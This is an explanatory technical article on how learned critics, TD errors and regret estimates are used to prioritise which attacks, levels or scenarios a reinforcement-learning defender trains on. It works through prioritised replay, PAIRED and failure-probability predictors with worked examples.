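# Prioritised selection of attacks for adversarial training with learned critics

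## Why choose which attacks to train on, and how can a critic choose them?

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs or situations designed to make it fail. The method first became established in image classification, where a change too small for a person to see can cause a neural network to mislabel an image. Researchers have since applied it to simulated robots, driving software and language models. The model being trained is called the defender. A candidate attack is anything that could challenge the defender during training, such as an altered photograph, a gust of wind in a physics simulator or a hostile prompt. Robustness is how well the defender performs under attack, measured where possible on attacks that were not used in training.

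A training run rarely has enough compute to use every candidate attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation that known attacks need. The least demanding need one forward and one backward pass through the defender's network for each input. Iterative attacks need tens or hundreds of passes, and the strongest test suites need thousands or more. Some attackers are neural networks that take little compute to run but first need a full training run of their own. If the defender acts in a simulator, every attack also has to run there step by step.

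Many attacks teach the defender nothing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a grid world that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even if an attacker wipes out nearly everything it observes. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent fails every time and gets no signal about how to do better. A very weak attack is also wasted because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. What counts as too weak or too strong changes as the defender improves, so an attack that was a good choice early in training may be a poor one later.

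Guided selection chooses attacks by score. In the methods covered here, the score comes from a critic, a learned model that estimates the expected return or chance of success for a state, an action or an attack. Random selection draws uniformly from the same pool of candidates. It needs no scores or extra network, and it is the baseline against which guided selection is compared.

### The min-max objective

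The usual formal statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The input $x$ is, for example, an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the defender's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the defender's answer gets worse. $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The symbol $\delta$ is a perturbation in this formula but an error further down. The goal is to find the parameters for which the worst permitted attack does the least damage, averaged over the data.

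The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so attack algorithms approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of fixed size in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and after each one moves the result back into $S$ if it has left. The outer problem is then ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Reinforcement learning, where the defender acts over time for reward, has the same structure with the signs reversed, so the defender maximises a total reward that the attacker minimises.

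Read literally, this objective leaves nothing to select, because only the worst attack matters. For a single image, there is also little difference in loss between the attacks a trainer might keep. When Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. The choice matters when candidates differ in strength, in kind, or in the situation they create, or when the worst attack is useless for training, as on the bridge. Schott and colleagues note in their survey that an extremely large set of permitted perturbations pushes the defender towards a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability. Guided selection therefore replaces the maximum with a probability distribution over the candidates, giving more weight to those from which the defender seems likely to learn.

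### Returns, critics and temporal-difference errors

Most of the scores come from reinforcement learning, which uses the following terms. At each time step, the defender is in a state $s$ (such as a car's position and speed) and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$ and enters a new state $s'$. Its policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

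The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. A critic is a network that learns to approximate one of these functions, since they are not known exactly in large problems.

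It learns by comparing its own predictions one step apart. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a simulated car is on a clear road and the critic predicts a return of 10. An attack blurs the camera image, and the car drifts onto the shoulder. The reward for that step is 1, and the critic predicts a return of 5 from the new state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the TD error is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 10 = -4.5$, which means the step went 4.5 worse than predicted. Training then lowers the prediction for the first state towards 5.5.

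Suppose that under the same blur the car stays in its lane half the time and reaches a state with value 10. The TD error is then $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$. The average TD error over the two outcomes is $-2.25$, which is also the action's estimated advantage, since $Q$ is 7.75 and $V$ is 10. A single TD error is thus a noisy estimate of the advantage, and it requires no extra computation because the critic's training already uses it.

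The TD error measures how wrong the critic was, which can differ from how badly the defender did. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses this difference to prioritise levels, where a level is one configuration of a training environment, such as a single maze layout. When a level is far beyond the defender's ability, every attempt fails, the critic soon predicts failure correctly, and the error is small. The error stays large on levels at the edge of the defender's ability, where some attempts succeed and others fail. This is the main argument for using the TD error, rather than failure alone, to choose what to train on.

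### The selection loop

Methods that otherwise differ a good deal share one cycle. A generator produces candidate attacks, a scorer rates them, and a sampler draws some for training with probabilities that depend on their scores. Training on these attacks changes the defender, so the scores need revising before the next draw.

Prioritized Level Replay runs the cycle once per episode. The program first decides at random whether to present an unseen level or replay an old one. The defender plays the level, and the program computes a score for it from the TD errors. It stores the score and the episode number in a list, which it later uses to choose among old levels. When the set of training levels is fixed, Jiang and colleagues raise the probability of replay as the share of levels already seen grows, so early training is mostly exploration and later training is mostly replay. The levels in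 their experiments are procedurally generated games and mazes that were not designed to defeat the defender, so they are candidate attacks only in the broad sense of situations that challenge it.

For attacks in particular, it matters what such a loop keeps in its replay buffer, the store of past experience or attacks from which training batches come. If the buffer holds attacks or levels, the program runs each one again to test how the current defender copes. Recorded experience takes much less computation to reuse, but it goes out of date because it shows only how an earlier version of the defender behaved.

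The two scores also become available at different times. A TD error is available only after the defender has faced an attack, so it can guide which attacks to repeat but cannot screen new ones. A critic whose input includes a description of the attack can score it before anyone runs it. This saves the most when attacks take a lot of resources to run, but only if the critic's predictions are accurate.

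A critic also has other uses in adversarial training that are easy to confuse with selection. An algorithm can generate attacks by following the critic's gradient to find the change in an observation or action that most lowers the predicted return. A critic can also help train the defender, as in actor-critic algorithms, where an actor network chooses actions and is updated to favour those the critic scores highly. In selection, by contrast, the attacks, or at least the options for them, already exist, and the critic's estimates determine which ones the defender will face.

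The reward-preserving system of Schott and colleagues uses critics for all of these jobs. The defender is a simulated running robot, already trained with a standard actor-critic algorithm, and the attacks alter its sensor readings. The gradient of a critic, passed back through the actor, sets the direction of the alteration. Separately trained critic networks estimate the expected return at different attack strengths. From 40 candidate strengths, each three quarters of the one before, the program finds the largest that should still let the defender earn a set fraction of the achievable reward. It then draws the strength it applies at random, with probabilities based on that value. The actor also continues to learn from a critic in the usual way. A result about one of these jobs does not carry over to the others. For example, finding that a critic's gradient produces damaging attacks is not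 evidence that a critic's scores identify instructive ones.

### Prioritised experience replay

The best-known rule for using scores to decide what to sample comes from *Prioritized Experience Replay* by Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015). They trained agents to play Atari video games, with no attacker involved, using a replay buffer of the last million transitions. Each transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. Earlier agents sampled from the buffer at random. Schaul and colleagues argue that an agent would ideally replay the transitions from which it can currently learn most. They couldn't measure this directly, so they used the size of the TD error instead.

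"Prioritized Experience Replay" motivates its method with a toy problem in which one wrong action ends the episode and the only reward comes after $n$ correct actions in a row. Random play finds the reward with probability $2^{-n}$, so the replay buffer fills with near-identical failures and contains very few successes. An oracle that always replayed the most useful transition learned exponentially faster than random replay. Replaying the transition with the largest absolute TD error achieved much of that speed-up.

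Always taking the largest error has drawbacks outside toy problems. The program recomputes an error only when it replays the item, so one that scored low on its first visit may never return. A chance spike in the reward can push a worthless item to the top. And errors shrink slowly in a neural network, so the same few items come up over and over. The remedy is to draw at random with unequal odds:

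$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

$P(i)$ is the probability of drawing item $i$, and $p_i$ is its priority. In the simplest version, $p_i$ is $|\delta_i|$ plus a small constant, which ensures that every item can be drawn. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the priorities affect $P(i)$. Each new item gets the highest priority so far, so it is almost certain to be drawn at least once.

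Drawing unevenly changes the average on which the critic trains. To compensate, each drawn item gets a correction weight that scales down its effect on the parameters:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of items in the buffer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, from none at 0 to full at 1. The program divides all the weights by the largest so that they never enlarge an update.

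Suppose a buffer holds four attacks, A to D, with absolute TD errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Ignoring the small constant, the priorities sum to 8 when $\alpha = 1$, so A is selected with probability $4/8$. When $\alpha = 0$, every priority becomes 1 and the rule reduces to random selection. The table shows the weights for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. A's weight is $1/(4 \times 0.5) = 0.5$, which becomes 0.25 after division by the largest weight, 2.

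| Attack | Absolute TD error | Chance, α = 0 | Chance, α = 0.6 | Chance, α = 1 | Weight | Weight after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.261 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.172 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.172 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the program draws A, trains on it, and finds that A's error has fallen from 4 to 1. The priorities are now 1, 2, 1 and 1, so B has a 0.4 chance of being drawn and each of the others has a 0.2 chance. If the program didn't update A's priority, it would keep drawing A half the time.

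Multiplying each chance in the $\alpha = 1$ column by its final weight gives 0.125 for all four attacks. A is selected four times as often as C, but each selection of A counts a quarter as much. With full correction, the average update is therefore the same as under random selection, apart from its overall size. The only remaining effect of prioritising is that large errors get many small steps instead of a few big ones. With partial correction, the net emphasis follows an exponent of $\alpha(1-\beta)$. Schaul and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.6$ for this version and raised $\beta$ steadily from 0.4 to 1, so the net exponent falls from 0.36 to zero.

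That suits their purpose of training a critic with accurate averages. In adversarial training, the aim may be to give certain attacks more influence on what the defender learns, and full correction would cancel that. Prioritized Level Replay applies no such weights, so a level that comes up more often has more influence on training.

A second version of the rule sorts the buffer by error, largest first, and sets each attack's priority to one over its rank. At $\alpha = 1$, the four attacks are then drawn with probabilities 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, with the tie between C and D broken arbitrarily. If a glitch raised A's error from 4 to 400, the proportional rule would give A 99% of the draws, while the ranked rule would still give it 48%.

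Adding ranked prioritisation to the Deep Q-Network, a standard game-playing algorithm of the time, raised the score on 41 of 49 Atari games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Against a stronger baseline over 57 games, proportional prioritisation raised the median from 111% to 128%, and learning was about twice as fast overall. These figures measure learning speed and game scores, and are not direct evidence of robustness because nobody was attacking the agents.

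The same paper has a small supervised learning experiment with no critic, in which each example's score is the defender's own most recent error on it. The experimenters removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard handwriting dataset and left the test set balanced. Sampling by error beat random sampling and came close to a version that used knowledge of the imbalance, in which the experimenters multiplied the errors on the rare digits by 100. So the sampling rule does not need a learned scorer, and a critic is worth using only if it beats signals that take less compute, as well as random sampling.

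The rule can also bias the critic towards outliers, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) show in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* that high-error samples mislead the actor.

### What there is to select

Methods differ more in what they select than in how they calculate the selection. They may select a perturbation, which is a specific change to an image, a sensor reading or an action, or they may select a setting of the attack, such as its strength, type or timing, and let a fixed procedure determine the rest. In driving and robotics, they often select a scenario, such as a road layout with other vehicles, a maze or a floor with unusual friction. For language models, they usually select a prompt meant to elicit an answer that the model should refuse to give.

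Candidate attacks differ in how much compute they take and how easy they are to search. A one-step perturbation of an image takes so little compute that scoring it may take as much as training on it. A traffic scenario can take thousands of simulator steps, so there is far more to gain from a good forecast. Attack strength is a single number, so a program can simply try a grid of values. Prompts are harder to search because there are enormously many of them, and two that look alike may have quite different effects.

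No single standard method has emerged. For the choice of opponent alone, the survey by Schott and colleagues lists a fixed attacker, an attacker that trains alongside the defender, a mixture of one attacker's past versions, and a population of attackers sampled either uniformly or by priority. It also lists selection after the episodes have been played. EPOpt, a method from 2017, plays a batch of episodes under varied conditions and trains only on those with the lowest returns, which guides selection without a learned score.

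## How are temporal-difference errors and regret estimates used to replay hard cases?

Prioritized Level Replay stores an identifier for each level, such as the random seed that generates it. This lets the defender replay an old level with its current policy, so the training data is always new and only the level's score can go out of date.

### Scoring a level from the critic's errors

During an episode, the program records the TD error $\delta_t$ at every step $t$. A single TD error depends heavily on the critic's prediction for the next state, and a wrong prediction there can make the error large on a level that has nothing to teach. Jiang and colleagues therefore add up the errors over the rest of the episode, with less weight on later ones. The result is the generalised advantage estimate:

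$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

$T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\lambda = 0$, $A_t$ is the TD error at step $t$. When $\lambda = 1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and $A_t$ is the discounted return the defender earned from step $t$ onwards minus the critic's prediction at step $t$. Values in between balance the critic's bias against the noise of a single episode.

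The original score for a level is the average size of these estimates:

$$S_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |A_t|$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this equals the mean absolute TD error. Jiang and colleagues ignore the sign because they assume that errors of either sign are worth learning from, and because positive and negative errors would otherwise cancel.

A later paper with several of the same researchers drops this score. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, argue that it may be good for training the critic quickly, but that over a long run it can favour policies whose results vary widely. They want the score to estimate regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the return the defender gets. Nobody knows the best achievable return in general, so they use two approximations. Positive value loss counts only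 the steps that went better than predicted:

$$S_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(A_t,\, 0)$$

The other, maximum Monte Carlo, is the gap between the best return seen and the critic's estimate:

$$S_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest return the defender has achieved on that level so far in training. Positive value loss is a heavily biased estimate of regret because it compares the critic's predictions with the returns of the current policy, which may be poor. Using $R_{\max}$ instead removes some of that bias.

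Suppose a driving policy has played three levels of two steps each, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. All the reward comes at the end, and on each level the critic predicts the same return at both steps, so the first TD error is zero. The best return so far is 10 on each level.

| Level | Critic's prediction | Return this time | TD errors | Mean absolute TD error | Positive value loss | Gap to best return |
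|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 8 | 0 | 0, −8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bend | 4 | 10 | 0, +6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Junction | 1 | 2 | 0, +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |

Each score puts a different level first. The merge has the largest error because the defender usually manages it but crashed this time. Its positive value loss is zero because nothing in the episode went better than predicted. At the junction, the critic is nearly right, so both error scores are small. But the defender once earned 10 there and its expected return is now 1, so the junction has the largest gap between best and expected return. If the 10 came from luck, the junction isn't a good level to train on, because training can't recover that return.

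None of the three scores can identify a solvable level that the defender has never come close to solving. On such a level, the critic predicts 0 and the defender's best return so far is 0, so all three scores are near zero even though the true regret might be 10.

### Mixing scores with staleness

The program turns scores into probabilities by rank and then mixes in a second distribution that favours levels the defender hasn't played for a while:

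$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}(i)^{-1/\tau}}{\sum_j \text{rank}(j)^{-1/\tau}} \;+\; \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability falls with rank, $c$ is the current episode number, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the defender last played level $i$. The staleness share $\rho$ ensures that the defender still revisits a level with an old, low score.

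In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues set both $\tau$ and $\rho$ to 0.1. This makes the exponent 10, so the second-ranked level has a weight of $1/1024$ and the top level takes 99.9% of the score-based draws. Suppose the three levels above are ranked by mean absolute TD error, and the defender last played the merge, bend and junction 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. Their replay probabilities are then about 91%, 2% and 7%. The junction is replayed more than three times as often as the bend, despite its lower score, because its score is older. With these settings, the rule replays the top level most of the time, and nearly all replays of other levels are due to staleness.

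If the supply of levels is unlimited, the program keeps a fixed-size buffer. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one least likely to be replayed, but only if the new level has a higher score.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. Defenders trained on 200 levels of each game and played 100 unseen ones. Replay raised the average test return by 28% over random selection, with statistically significant gains on 10 of the 16 games. These gains appeared only when the program used both scores and staleness. Results also depended on which score it used. The one-step TD error and several measures of the policy's uncertainty helped on some games but had no effect or made results worse on others.

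They also looked for the shift towards harder levels that the theory predicts. In two families of small mazes, they grouped the levels by difficulty, without giving the program this information, and tracked how often it chose each group. It gradually chose harder levels more often, though in one maze family this shift began only after about 4,000 updates. The curves come from one randomly selected run per environment, so they illustrate the effect more than they establish it.

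### Estimating regret with a second agent

A second agent can reveal that a level is solvable when the defender's own record can't. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train three networks together in a method they named PAIRED. One is the defender, another is a rival agent that attempts the same levels, and the third is a generator that builds the levels. In a maze, the generator places the starting point, the goal and then one obstacle at a time. The defender and the rival each play the finished maze several times, and the program estimates regret as

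$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_j U_j^{\text{rival}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j^{\text{defender}}$$

where $U_j$ is the return of an agent's $j$-th episode and $n$ is the number of episodes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the generator and the rival for raising this number and the defender for lowering it. The estimate comes from returns that the agents actually earned, with no TD error in it. PAIRED also creates its levels instead of selecting them from a pool, and it keeps no replay buffer of them.

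If the generator walls off the goal, both agents fail, so the difference between their scores is zero and the generator gets no reward. A generator rewarded for the defender's failure alone would get its highest reward from such a maze. Among the levels the defender fails, regret is also higher for the easier ones. Suppose finishing quickly brings a bonus, so that the rival scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, while the defender scores 0 in both. The generator gets a larger reward for the short maze. Once the defender can solve it, that reward disappears and the generator has to build something harder.

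Dennis and colleagues prove that the defender has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof also assumes that the rival and the generator jointly play their best response to the defender, so that no coordinated change by the pair would raise the regret. Without this assumption, the defender is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the rival on every level, which means little if the rival is weak. Training with several agents may also never reach an equilibrium.

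PAIRED defenders solved 40% of trials in a human-designed labyrinth they had never seen, and 18% in a harder maze. Defenders trained against a generator rewarded for their failures solved 10% in the labyrinth and none in the harder maze. Defenders trained on random mazes solved no trials in either.

In a second test, which was closer to an attack in the usual sense, the generator applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The experimenters raised the limit on these torques over the first 300 rounds of training. After they removed the limit, the failure-seeking generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED generator left the task solvable, and its defender performed better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass and friction.

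The maze result depends on how many obstacles the random mazes could contain. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues point out that the random baseline had up to 25 per maze, whereas PAIRED had up to 50. When they allowed both methods up to 50, random mazes produced the better defender.

### Joining replay to a generator

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* treats Prioritized Level Replay and PAIRED as halves of one system, in which a generator proposes new levels and a curator chooses which existing ones to replay. Prioritized Level Replay has a random generator and a curator, while PAIRED has a trained generator and no curator. A generator that learns by gradient updates adapts slowly as the defender changes, but a curator can switch to a different stored level at once.

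The main change to Prioritized Level Replay is that the defender now learns only from levels the curator has screened. When the defender plays a new level, the program scores the level and may add it to the buffer, but it updates the defender's parameters only after replays. Each new level therefore takes a full simulator episode just to score.

The reason comes from the game-theoretic analysis. Let $p$ be the share of training episodes in which a regret-maximising curator picks the level, with random levels making up the rest. Let $B^-$ and $B^+$ be the lowest and highest possible returns. At equilibrium, the defender's worst-case regret exceeds the best possible figure by at most

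$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

If returns run from 0 to 10 and half the training levels are random, the bound is 10, the whole range, so it rules nothing out. It falls to zero only when $p = 1$, meaning the defender learns from no random levels.

A counterexample in the proof, simplified here with round numbers, shows how random levels cause the harm. Suppose there are two hard levels and many ordinary ones. A bold policy picks at random between mastering one hard level and mastering the other. It averages 5 on each hard level, where 10 is achievable, and 0 on the ordinary ones, where 3 is achievable. A cautious policy averages 3 on every level. The bold policy's worst-case regret is 5, and the cautious policy's is 7.

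If half of training uses the hard levels and half uses random ones, nearly all of them ordinary, the bold policy earns 2.5 on average and the cautious policy earns 3. Training therefore favours the cautious policy, although it is less robust by this measure. On the curator's levels alone, the bold policy earns 5 and the cautious policy earns 3.

The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues don't prove that training gets there. The guarantee also assumes a curator that maximises true regret over every possible level, but the actual curator uses an estimate of regret and a buffer of levels that the generator happened to propose. If the set of possible levels leaves out something the defender will meet in use, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

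The same paper combines screening with PAIRED's generator in a method called REPAIRED. The defender and the rival each have their own buffer and learn only from replays. The generator still learns from regret on new levels. In theory this works as well as the random generator with screening, since both the generator and the curator maximise regret.

In practice it didn't. The table gives average returns over eight test mazes, with ten training runs per method and 250 million simulator steps per run.

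| Method | Source of new levels | Replay by score | Learns from new levels | Average test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Random | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| PAIRED | Trained generator | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| REPAIRED | Trained generator | Yes | No | 0.4 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | Random | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Replay with screening | Random | Yes | No | 0.6 |

The advantage of screening over ordinary replay is within the margin of error here. It becomes statistically significant when both methods make the same number of updates, but screening then uses twice as many simulator steps. The evidence is clearer in a car-racing game, where the defenders trained for five million steps on random tracks and then drove on 20 replicas of Formula One circuits. Screening used the same number of steps as ordinary replay and half as many updates, and still beat it.

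PAIRED did badly at racing because its generator found tracks that happened to suit the rival. The tracks became simpler over time, and the defender learned to drive poorly even on easy ones. Replay fixed much of this, but REPAIRED still did worse than training on random tracks. So in both settings the best results came from carefully selecting among randomly generated levels, without a trained generator. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues expect this to change where there are too many possible levels for random search to find useful ones.

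### A driving curriculum

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) uses positive value loss to select traffic scenarios. The defender drives from camera images through simulated junctions without traffic lights. The program represents each scenario as a graph of points along the road, any of which can hold a vehicle or an obstacle. It can also change the other drivers' destinations, speeds and lane positions. None of these drivers tries to cause a crash, so the hard cases are difficult traffic rather than deliberate attacks.

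The buffer holds up to 1,000 scenarios, and the program fills half of it at random before training starts. In 80% of rounds it replays a batch of 32, chosen with a weight of 0.7 on the score ranking and 0.3 on staleness. An editor then makes two random changes to each scenario, such as adding a parked car or moving the destination. In the other rounds the program generates new scenarios from scratch. A new or edited scenario enters the buffer only if it scores higher than the worst one there. Editing relies on the assumption that a small change to a useful scenario usually gives another useful one, which random generation might take a long time to find.

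The number of vehicles and obstacles rose gradually during training, with some dips, although the program had no rule for adding traffic. On junctions held back for testing, the defender completed 80% of drives in light traffic and 56% in the heaviest, compared with 71% and 35% for a defender trained on random scenarios.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the TD errors, because Abouelazm and colleagues compare their full system with random scenarios and with a fixed set, but not with a version that keeps the editor and replays at random. Success rates also fluctuated a lot during training. In the heaviest traffic, their defender's success rate fell from 50% to 37% between two successive checkpoints before it recovered, so the nine-point gain in light traffic is not large by comparison.

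### Replaying experience gathered under attack

*Deep adversarial reinforcement learning for object disentangling* (Laux, 2019) trains a robot arm to separate tangled objects. An adversary controls the arm for the first few steps of each episode, and the defender continues from wherever the arm ends up. The adversary's reward is $-V(s')$, the negative of the defender's value estimate for the state it reaches, so it learns to steer the arm to positions from which the critic predicts a low return. The defender's starting positions therefore depend on the critic's value estimate rather than its TD error. Unlike regret, this reward doesn't distinguish positions the defender could learn to handle from those where even the best policy would get a low return.

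The adversary also makes success rarer, which makes learning harder. Laux gives the example of an agent that has to pass through a narrow door to reach a reward in another room, with a penalty for hitting the wall. If an adversary keeps starting the agent where a collision is likely, it may learn to stay put and never discover the reward.

Laux's remedy is advantage-based experience replay, which prioritises recorded steps that are likely to improve the current policy. It favours steps with a large positive advantage, whereas ordinary prioritised replay would rank steps with an equally large negative advantage just as high. The method selects among steps recorded after the adversary has acted, so it does not choose which attacks the defender faces. Laux claims that it can speed up learning, but attributes the gain in robustness to training with the adversary.

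### Using TD errors to measure the effect of an attack

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), the defender steers a drone past moving obstacles to a destination under the threat of spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite-navigation signals. The program starts with a policy that already has some robustness training, then alters the drone's observations by following a gradient. It increases the strength of these alterations in stages and doesn't use TD errors to select attacks.

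At each stage, the program compares the distribution of TD errors with the distribution from the stage before, using the earlier critic as a reference. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance by which one set of values has to move to become the other. For two equally large samples, this can be computed by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between paired values. If the errors were −1, 0 and 1 at one stage and are −4, −1 and 2 at the next, the differences are 3, 1 and 1, and the distance is about 1.67. The training objective penalises this distance so that the critic doesn't lose what it learned under weaker attacks. The attacks get stronger as part of a curriculum, and the program uses TD errors to measure distribution shift rather than to select attacks for replay.

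Panda and colleagues tested the defender on spoofing attacks absent from its training. Under a fixed false signal, it completed 99–100% of missions, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. A policy with no robustness training did better than those methods, though much worse than the new defender, which suggests that they were weak baselines for this task. Panda and colleagues also prove a bound on how much performance can fall under a new attack, provided that the attack's TD-error distribution stays close to that of the last training stage. Checking this condition for a particular attack requires collecting TD errors under that attack.

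## How can a model predict which scenarios will make the defender fail?

To choose among scenarios the defender hasn't played, a program must predict how the defender will do in them. Good predictions help most when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues built such a predictor in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) to test agents after training. Later researchers used similar predictors during training.

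### Why random testing misses rare failures

If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, random testing needs $1/p$ episodes on average to find one failure. The chance that $N$ episodes contain no failure is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small.

Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 30,000 episodes would find no falls about three times in four. Even 300,000 episodes, more than the training took, would have a 6.5% chance of finding none. Rare failures also leave a predictor little to learn from, since those 300,000 episodes would contain only two or three falls on average.

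### Learning from weaker agents

The solution is to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. During training, the program records each starting condition $x$, a description $k$ of the agent at that time, and whether the episode ended in failure. The description says how far training had progressed and how much random noise the program was adding to the agent's actions. A network then learns to predict

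$$f(x, k) = P(\text{failure} \mid x, k)$$

This failure probability predictor is a critic for a hypothetical attacker that receives a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails. It learns from data already produced while training the agent, but Uesato and colleagues leave out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often.

They use a simplified case to explain why data from weaker agents helps. Suppose $f(x,k) = g(x)\,h(k)$, where $g$ measures how hard the starting condition is and $h$ how weak the agent is. If earlier agents fail once in 100 episodes and the final one once in 100,000, the earlier agents supply 1,000 times as many failures per episode for learning $g$. The estimate of $h$ for the final agent may be far off, but that error multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of starting conditions doesn't change. Real failure probabilities don't factorise exactly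 like this. If the final agent fails in ways that its predecessors never did, the predictor won't find those failures.

To search for a failure, the program draws $n$ starting conditions at random, scores them all with the network, and runs the simulator only on the highest-scoring one. If the agent survives, the program draws a new set. Searching all possible starting conditions for the highest score would be difficult, and the result might be one that the network scores wrongly.

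The tests covered two domains, with five agents in each. In the racing simulator, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In the humanoid domain, the starting condition was a standing pose, and a failure was a fall. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as a median over the agents.

| Domain | Random testing | Replay of past failures | Predictor | Median saving over random testing |
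|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No usable cases | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The replay method reruns starting conditions that caused failures in training. It needs no learned model, but an agent can learn to handle those cases and still fail elsewhere. This happened with one humanoid agent. Replay found no failures, so the search had to fall back on random testing.

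The time savings are smaller because the predictor has to be trained first. Including training, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The result doesn't depend on a precise choice of $n$, the number of candidates, which was 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. With a tenth as many, the median search took 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid.

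A second experiment gives some evidence on whether the predictor covers the different kinds of failure, which finding one failure quickly doesn't show. The program accepted each random starting condition with probability $f^{\alpha}$ and ran the agent on the accepted ones. It then estimated the overall failure rate, weighting each failure by $1/f^{\alpha}$ to undo the selection. If the predictor gave very low scores to some kinds of failure, the few that were accepted would have very large weights and make the estimate erratic. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, against 510,000 for random testing, and 750 for driving, against 11,000.

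All these figures measure the search for failures, not the robustness gained by training. Uesato and colleagues suggested feeding the failures back into training but didn't try it. They did use the predictor to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. The chosen version was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing, but no agent was trained on the failures.

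### When training does not improve steadily

The robustness of those 50 versions rose and fell during training, and the last version was not reliably among the best, which also points to a weakness in the method. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on other tasks and found that its performance varied widely. They blame uneven progress in training, because the failures of earlier versions may then have little to do with those of the final one. They also object that the predictor never learns from the failures found during testing.

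The predictor did better in their published results than this criticism suggests. They trained a controller to brake a car before it hit an obstacle, and in a harder version they added a patch of road with different friction. Random testing took an average of 10,738 episodes to find a failure in the first task and 22,252 in the second, while the predictor took 6 and 36.

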